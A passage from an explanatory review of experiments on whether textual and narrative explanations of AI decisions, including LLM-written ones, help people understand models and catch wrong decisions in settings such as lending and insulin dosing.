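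- ELSE IF income is 2,000 or less, THEN reject.
- ELSE refer.

The last line is short, but to find out who gets referred, a reader has to work through the other three and exclude the applicants they cover. In a *decision set*, each rule can be read without the others. Two rules would cover the referred applicants, one for incomes between 2,000 and 3,000 with repayments below 50 per cent, and one for incomes of at least 3,000 with repayments between 30 and 50 per cent.

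Lakkaraju and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions about the boundaries between decisions and to write descriptions of the cases that receive a given decision. People did both tasks faster and more accurately with decision sets than with competing rule-based models. Writing a description is a demanding test, because someone who can correctly describe in her own words which cases the model accepts has understood that part of the model.

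However, the learned decision sets also tended to be smaller than the competing models, so readers may have benefited from having less to read as well as from the independence of the rules. Since every participant read if-then rules, the experiment doesn't test whether text is better than a chart. It does show that people can understand one set of if-then rules much better than another.

Researchers have since also used compact rule sets to describe black-box models and studied which kinds of complexity make a decision set harder to follow. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rules with feature weights on forward simulation and counterfactual questions.

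That paper scores the answers to counterfactual questions twice, once against the AI and once against the explanation. In one of its modelling results, the answers reached by working backwards from feature weights matched the explanation about 71 per cent of the time but matched the AI only about 45 per cent of the time. These figures describe a modelled way of reasoning, not a group of readers, but they illustrate how someone could use an explanation as intended and still be wrong about the model.

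### Stories written by language models

BT-45 and the weather program built their texts from hand-written rules. Since 2023, most researchers have instead used large language models, which write far more fluently, so the poor narrative that held back BT-45 should be much less of a problem.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) provides the clearest evidence in favour of such texts for lay readers. GPT-4 received a table of SHAP values and instructions to write a fluent, plausible story of at most eight sentences about the most important features, ending with a summary. In one of the paper's surveys, 68 lay people took the role of a bank employee and answered questions about a credit-scoring model. Everyone answered four questions with stories and the same four with SHAP plots, each time about a different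 applicant.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 points |
| What would happen if two features changed? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 points |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 points |

The difference on the summary question is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 64 points. For the question about changed features, the same calculation gives about 0 to 33 points. Martens and colleagues report p = 0.029 for that question, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of the stories. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The difference on the third question was not significant (p = 0.237).

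The summary question also favours the stories by design. GPT-4 had to end each story with a summary, and readers were asked to recognise a good summary. Readers who saw a plot had to compose one themselves from a long list of bars. The question about changed features is probably a better test of whether people understand the model, and the stories' advantage is smaller and less certain there.

The fourth question asked participants to decide for themselves whether to grant the loan. They agreed with the model 44.1 per cent of the time in both formats, so the stories didn't bring their decisions closer to the model's. The question had no correct answer, so agreement with the model doesn't measure accuracy. Participants took about 10.6 per cent longer with the stories.

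One of the published stories, about an applicant the model rejected, wrongly states that he owns his home, although the data list him as renting. It also describes his savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks as "significant". A bank employee who relied on this story would have a false picture of the applicant and might even pass it on to him. In another of the surveys, lay readers found 93.2 per cent of the stories convincing.

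Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether narrative explanations improve decisions that have a right answer. Their 320 online participants judged either whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. For each of 20 cases, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. One group saw only these, while the other three also read GPT-4o's reasons, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

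The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), and the type of explanation accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in it. However, people followed GPT-4o significantly more often with the neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that this didn't improve accuracy because much of the increase came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong.

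This experiment was larger than the one by Martens and colleagues and used a more practical measure, but it doesn't contradict their result. It had no charts, so it compared the stories with no explanation at all. Participants also didn't have to guess what GPT-4o would predict. A reader might understand why GPT-4o predicted that a student would fail, yet be unable to tell that the student passed.

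The two experiments also used different kinds of explanation. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 SHAP values from a separate model, so its explanations were at least based on something measured. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o justified its own predictions without any such measurements. It would be surprising if people could use explanations like that to tell good predictions from bad ones.

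Both experiments used language models that are several generations old. Marusich and colleagues compared the original texts with new ones from more recent models and said they didn't expect substantially different results. That is a reasonable guess about the effect of the wording, but a more accurate model would also give people better predictions to follow.

Other recent work still relies on readers' self-reports. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares explanatory charts alone with the same charts plus text that a language model generates from the images. This is a good way to find out what text adds, but the study measures *perceived* understanding and *perceived* trust. A performance test would also be useful, since the neonatal staff preferred graphs but did better with text.

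### What makes the difference?

When people do better with a text, there are at least three possible reasons. They may find sentences easier to take in than charts. The writer may have picked out what matters. Or people who are bad with numbers may be able to follow the text but not the chart. A bank needs to know which it is, because a shorter chart would be enough if the text helps by picking out what matters, and only some customers would need the text if it helps only people who are bad with numbers.

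Suppose a model uses 20 facts about each applicant, and a bank tests its explanations on customers. If one group gets a chart of all 20 and another gets a text about the top four, a better result for the text could come from the wording or from dropping 16 facts. Two more groups would settle it:

| | All 20 facts | Top four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | group A | group B |
| Text | group C | group D |

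Comparing B with D isolates the effect of the wording, and comparing A with B isolates the effect of the selection. Martens and colleagues had only the equivalent of A and D, so they can't separate the two effects. The neonatal experiments have the same limitation, and are further complicated because experts did the selecting. BT-45 provided a second kind of text, but it differed from the experts' text in both content and style, so the experiments can't show which of the two it lacked.

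The weather experiment comes closer in one respect, because the higher winnings of players who saw both formats can't come from additional data. These players had the same graphics as the graphics-only group, and the text was based on the same forecasts. But the text may have drawn their attention to the important part of the graphics, which is a kind of selection. An arrow or a coloured box might have worked just as well.

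In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) take care to isolate the text, but they tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rather than people. The two language models judged another model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In the first of five experiments, one condition supplied the forecast, the input data, the SHAP values and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy. Another added a generated text about this material. The judges had to estimate how far off the forecast was by choosing one of four ranges.

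The judges were right 41.7 per cent of the time without the text and 39.2 per cent with it. The odds ratio was 0.83, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.47 to 1.48. That interval corresponds to an accuracy of very roughly 25 to 51 per cent with the text, so the result is compatible with considerable harm or a moderate benefit. The judges did worse under every condition than they would have by always choosing one particular range, which was correct for 29 of the 60 forecasts (48 per cent).

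Even a precise result would be weak evidence about lay readers, because a language model can take in a table of SHAP values without the difficulty a person has, and the two judges had written the texts themselves. The design would still be worth repeating with people. It includes a placebo, a text without useful content, to test whether the mere presence of a text has an effect. Lukassen and colleagues report that the placebo raised the judges' confidence in much the same way as a real explanation. If bank customers reacted the same way, a lender could make them feel better informed without telling them anything useful.

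Numeracy is a plausible cause, because many people have real difficulty with probabilities. Gkatzia and colleagues cite research in Germany and the United States in which about 30 per cent of participants couldn't tell which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the greatest risk. Their own players took a short numeracy test after the game, and those who answered correctly tended to do better. But numerate people could do better with every format, so this doesn't show that text makes up for poor numeracy. To see what would, write a player's expected score as

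score = *a* + *bT* + *cN* + *dTN*

where *T* is 1 for text and 0 for graphics, and *N* is the result of the numeracy test. A positive *c* means that numerate people do better with graphics. The benefit of text for a given person is *b* + *dN*, so text helps less numerate people more only if *d* is negative. With made-up values of *b* = 30 and *d* = −8, someone with no correct answers would gain 30 points from the text, and someone with four would lose 2. Gkatzia and colleagues report that numeracy predicts scores, but they report no estimate of *d*.

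Differences between groups can't replace a direct measure of numeracy. Women benefited from the weather texts, but gender is a poor proxy for numeracy. In the neonatal unit, junior nurses gained most from the expert texts, averaging 0.43 with text and 0.31 with graphs. But there were only eight of them, the differences between staff groups were not significant, and junior nurses mainly lack experience with sick babies rather than numeracy.

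Estimating *d* would also take a large experiment. If half the participants have high numeracy and half have low, detecting a difference in benefit between the halves takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size. The weather experiment had 442 players and produced no clear result even for the average benefit of text alone over graphics. Marusich and colleagues tested their 320 participants' ability to understand risks but didn't use the results in their main analyses. Nobody in their experiment saw a chart, so those results could at most show whether less numerate people do better with explanations than without them.

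## Controlled experiments: does text help people catch wrong decisions?

Someone can learn to predict a model's decisions and still accept the wrong ones. A loan officer who knows the bank's policy can correctly predict that the program will accept an applicant with few debts and a recorded income of 3,400 euros. But if she really earns 1,400 and a clerk mistyped the figure, knowing the policy won't reveal the mistake. To catch it, the officer has to compare the decision, or the reason given for it, with something outside the explanation, such as a payslip.

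*Overreliance* means following a system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means ignoring it when it is right. To measure either, researchers have to include some outputs they know are wrong and count people's answers to right and wrong outputs separately. Helping people catch errors is one form of *utility*, which Sun defines as whether an explanation helps people reach a goal such as a better decision. Sun treats utility as separate from how faithful or plausible the explanation is.

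### An average can hide missed errors

A made-up experiment shows why the separate counts matter. People review 100 loan decisions by a program that gets 80 right and 20 wrong. They can only agree or disagree with each one.

| | Agree with right decisions | Agree with wrong decisions | Errors caught | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 10 of 20 | 66 of 100 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 6 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
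| Explanation that helps people check | 90% | 30% | 14 of 20 | 86 of 100 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct answers by 12, but people catch fewer errors than before. They agree with the program more often whether it is right or wrong, which produces more correct answers overall because the program is usually right.

Let *q* be the share of the program's decisions that are right, *a* the share of right decisions people agree with, and *b* the share of wrong decisions they agree with. Then

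accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

If an explanation makes people accept both right decisions (*a*) and wrong ones (*b*) 20 points more often, their accuracy changes by 20 × (2*q* − 1) points, where *q* is the share of decisions the program gets right. Accuracy rises by 12 points if the program is right 80 per cent of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls if it is right less often than that. The same text can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how often the program is right.

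This makes some positive results hard to interpret. In an experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations answered 74 per cent of questions correctly, against 68 per cent for those who saw only the recommendations (p = 0.02) and 46 per cent for those who saw neither. Because the AI did so much better than unaided people, simply agreeing with it more often would probably have raised the average. The six-point gain could also come from people catching more of the AI's errors, and the average alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

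### Insulin advice from a faulty program

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested understanding in one experiment and reliance in another. Their participants were Dutch adults without diabetes, who imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious program looked at factors such as temperature, sleep and planned exercise, and advised a higher or lower dose than usual.

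One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule that gave, for example, the temperature at which the advice would have been different. Instead of the rule, the third group saw two past situations: a similar one in which the same advice had been correct, and a different one in which the other advice had been correct.

In the first experiment, 45 people worked through 18 situations and then predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones. They also said which of three factors had decided it. People who had read rules were significantly better at naming the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions (p = 0.264). The rules also made people feel they understood the program better. Across all participants, this feeling had almost no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

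For the second experiment, with 45 other people, the researchers shifted some of the program's thresholds so that it was wrong a third of the time. For example, the correct policy was to take more insulin above 26 degrees, but the program advised this only above 31. Participants practised on 18 situations, with feedback on whether they had chosen the right dose, and then chose a dose in 30 more.

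Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, compared with no explanation. The result is clear for examples (p < 0.001) but fragile for rules (p = 0.049). The researchers affected the rules result by excluding one person from that group who followed the advice only a third of the time. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the choice of dose (p = 0.192).

van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice "even when incorrect". However, they counted how often people followed the advice regardless of whether it was right, which isn't quite a measure of overreliance. Because there were only two possible doses and a third of the advice was wrong, the missing figure follows from the formula above:

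change in following wrong advice = 1.5 × (change in following any advice − change in accuracy)

For instance, if explanations led people to follow advice 15 points more often and raised their accuracy by 3 points, people would have followed wrong advice 18 points more often. The paper describes the improvements in accuracy as marginal, so its conclusion is probably right, although it is based on only about 15 people per group.

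The rules accurately described what the program did. A participant could read that the advice would change above 31 degrees, but she could recognise this threshold as faulty only if she knew that the correct one was 26. She could work that out only from her 18 practice situations, which involved nine different factors. People can use a faithful explanation to spot a bad rule only if they have some idea of what a good rule would be. Several participants said afterwards that the explanations lacked a causal rationale, and van der Waa and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor results.

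### Specialists and a fuzzy decision tree

Specialists might do better, since they know how such models go wrong. Fernández and colleagues asked 26 researchers with a background in fuzzy systems, 20 of whom had a doctorate, to look for errors in a fuzzy decision tree. The tree sorts beers by style, like the model in the survey by Stepin and colleagues. For each beer, participants saw its measurements, a diagram of the tree with the active branches highlighted, and a list of each style's typical properties.

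They also read one of two versions of a verbal explanation. In the regular version, they might read that a beer is a stout because it has a brown or black colour and a "session" (the brewers' word for weak) or standard strength. The *context-aware* version added which of these properties are usual for a stout and which, like session strength, are unusual.

Each participant judged four beers, two that the tree had classified correctly and two that it had got wrong. They could call the classification correct, doubtful or incorrect. With 13 people in each group, that makes 26 judgements of right classifications and 26 of wrong ones. These are the counts, worked out from the published percentages:

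| | Regular explanation | Context-aware explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right classification, called correct | 20 | 20 |
| Right classification, called doubtful | 4 | 4 |
| Right classification, called incorrect | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong classification, called correct | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong classification, called doubtful | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong classification, called incorrect | 2 | 5 |

The bottom row is only weak evidence that added context helps people detect errors, though Fernández and colleagues take it as support for their hypothesis that it does. The groups differ by three judgements, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time, even if we treat all the judgements as independent. Both groups accepted the same number of wrong classifications.

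Whether the three judgements matter also depends on what happens to doubtful cases. If a loan officer passes every case she doubts to a colleague, then "doubtful" has the same effect as "incorrect", and each group flagged 10 errors out of 26. The context-aware group took longer, averaging 82 seconds on the last beer against 29 for the other group.

People who could read the diagram of the tree and knew they were looking for mistakes still accepted 16 out of 26 wrong classifications (62 per cent). This is worrying for lay readers, because a loan applicant has no diagram and usually no reason to suspect a mistake.

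Still, part of the task may have been impossible. According to the list of typical properties, a brown beer of standard strength could be a porter or a stout, and no explanation of the tree's reasoning can show which it is. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either version was better than no explanation. Even so, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task.

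### Describing where to rely on a model

The explanations so far are about what a model decided. A bank could instead tell its officers in advance where the model tends to go wrong ("check applications from self-employed people yourself"). Such advice also describes a region of cases in words, but here the region is where a person should or shouldn't rely on the model.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, find such regions automatically and describe them in sentences. Their method, IntegrAI, works like this:

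1. People do a task alone and then with the model's advice. The researchers record their answers and whether they used the advice.
2. For each case, a program compares the person's own answer with the model's. If only the model was right, the best action was to rely on it. Otherwise it was to ignore it.
3. Another program turns each case into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar content (two pictures of empty motorways, say) become points that lie close together.
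4. The method searches for a group of neighbouring points in which the same action is usually best and people currently tend to choose the wrong one. It adds such regions one at a time.
5. A language model reads short captions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes them.
6. The method looks for the outside case that fits the sentence best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model sees these counterexamples and rewrites the sentence, and the step repeats.

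In step 4, a region consists of a centre *c*, a radius *γ* and a weight *w* for each number in the list. A case *x* belongs to it if its weighted distance from the centre is below the radius:

√(Σ *wᵢ*²(*xᵢ* − *cᵢ*)²) < *γ*

The search looks for the region with the largest gain, meaning the reduction in the number of errors if people followed the advice for that region instead of their present habits. It also sets a minimum and maximum size, so that a region has enough pictures to justify a lesson but doesn't cover so many that the lesson is too general to be useful.

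Step 6 matters more than it may seem. One region contained pictures of motorways at night without cars. The first description of this region mentioned a motorway at night in various kinds of weather but not the absence of cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description was of driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night.

People then learn the regions in short lessons. In each lesson, they try a case, find out whether they and the model were right, and read a description of the case's region, along with the recommendation and how accurate people and the model are in that region. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people had to describe the regions themselves. Only half described them accurately, and that half performed significantly better, so the team decided to supply the descriptions.

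Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in most conditions. In the first task, people decided whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

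| | Traffic lights | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the model | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Recommendations on screen, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). These are again overall averages, but they are more informative than usual because the model was no more accurate than the people. Following it more often at random would not have raised accuracy, so people must have got better at choosing when to use it or at the task itself.

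It is less clear that the sentences caused the improvement. Another group had lessons with practice cases and feedback but no descriptions, based on regions that a different method had found, and scored 80.4 per cent. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this group did not do significantly better than people with no lessons. But the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could also easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

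On the academic questions, the lessons had no effect. GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, so they had little to gain from overruling it. It also sometimes wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer the question, which may already have warned people. Recommendations without lessons seem to have made results about five points worse, although this could be chance (p = 0.101).

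A well-written sentence can also describe a badly chosen region. To test the search, Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and models with known strengths and weaknesses. They then measured how well the search recovered them, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It scored 0.17 on the academic questions and 0.02 on the road pictures. Two competing methods did slightly better on the pictures, at 0.05. An officer who reads "rely on the program for applicants under 30" cannot tell how well the sentence matches the program's real record.

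### Fluent answers from language models

When people ask a chatbot a question, they usually get an explanation whether they want one or not. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what such explanations do to people's judgement. They asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a language model. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. This is how often people gave the same answer as the model:

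| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agree with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase both appropriate reliance and overreliance. The increase for right answers is clear, but with only about 300 responses per figure, the true change for wrong answers could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 11 points. So the experiment is stronger evidence that explanations don't reduce overreliance than that they increase it. An increase does fit with what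 Marusich and colleagues found when people read GPT-4o's reasons.

People's ratings are clearer evidence. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the model had justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. With an explanation, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71 to 28 per cent for right answers and from 65 to 28 per cent for wrong ones. The explanations apparently satisfied people equally well in both cases.

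Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They used a score called the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

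With the models' usual explanations, people scored about 0.59. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, based on the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers. Those probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The longer the text, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version. A bank that lengthens its letters to seem more transparent may likewise make customers more confident in its decisions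 without helping them spot the wrong ones.

These models are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. But overreliance may still be just as much of a problem, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

### When checking costs less than trusting

People who follow a program without checking it may have reasons other than laziness. Mozannar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting two reasons why explanations often don't help: using the explanation to verify an answer may take too much effort, or the explanation may contain nothing that would let anyone verify the answer. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking quick and effective.

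Suppose a loan officer thinks 4 per cent of the program's decisions are wrong, and each wrong one costs the bank as much as 200 minutes of her time. Reading a whole file takes her 10 minutes and reveals half the errors. That saves an average of 0.04 × 200 × 0.5 = 4 minutes per file, less than the 10 she spends, so it isn't worth doing. Suppose instead that the explanation gives the figure that decided the case and the page it is on. Checking it takes one minute and reveals 80 per cent of the errors, which saves an average of 6.4 minutes, so it is worth doing every time.

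However, an explanation that makes checking easier can also make her expect fewer errors. If it reads so well that she thinks only 0.5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the saving she expects from checking falls to 0.8 minutes, and she will skip even the one-minute check.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources mostly helped. When answers came without explanations, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent and increased agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 per cent. Links added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on a question when the model was right and half a minute when it was wrong, presumably because people then had to resolve the contradictions they found. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the model when the sources contradicted it.

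People opened a link in only 28 per cent of cases, though, and many took the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. This was harmless in the experiment because the links were real and relevant. When an explanation came with the links, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 77 per cent. People may have felt that, with an explanation, they didn't need to check the answer themselves.

Readers can catch some errors without an outside source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and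 only three questions were involved, so something else about those questions might explain the difference. But an explanation should help in a case like the Brazil one, because readers can find the error by dividing one number by the other.

A program can also warn people directly that its answer may be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had the language models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the usual explanations. The vague wording helped, although it described how reliable an answer was and not how the model had reached it.

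The benefit comes from a simulation, because nobody in that experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. The matched wording also didn't help people choose better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. They lacked the knowledge to act usefully on their doubts. A loan officer who doubts a decision is better placed, because she can ask for a payslip.

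This gives the bank another reason to put numbers next to its words. If a fault made the program accept someone who earns 1,500 euros, the officer could spot the contradiction in "a high income (1,500 euros)" without opening the file. The number would not help her catch the mistyped income of 3,400, which looks normal next to "high". For that she needs the payslip, or at least a page number. The bank could find out how much either addition helps by planting both kinds of error in old files and counting how many its officers catch with each version of the text.
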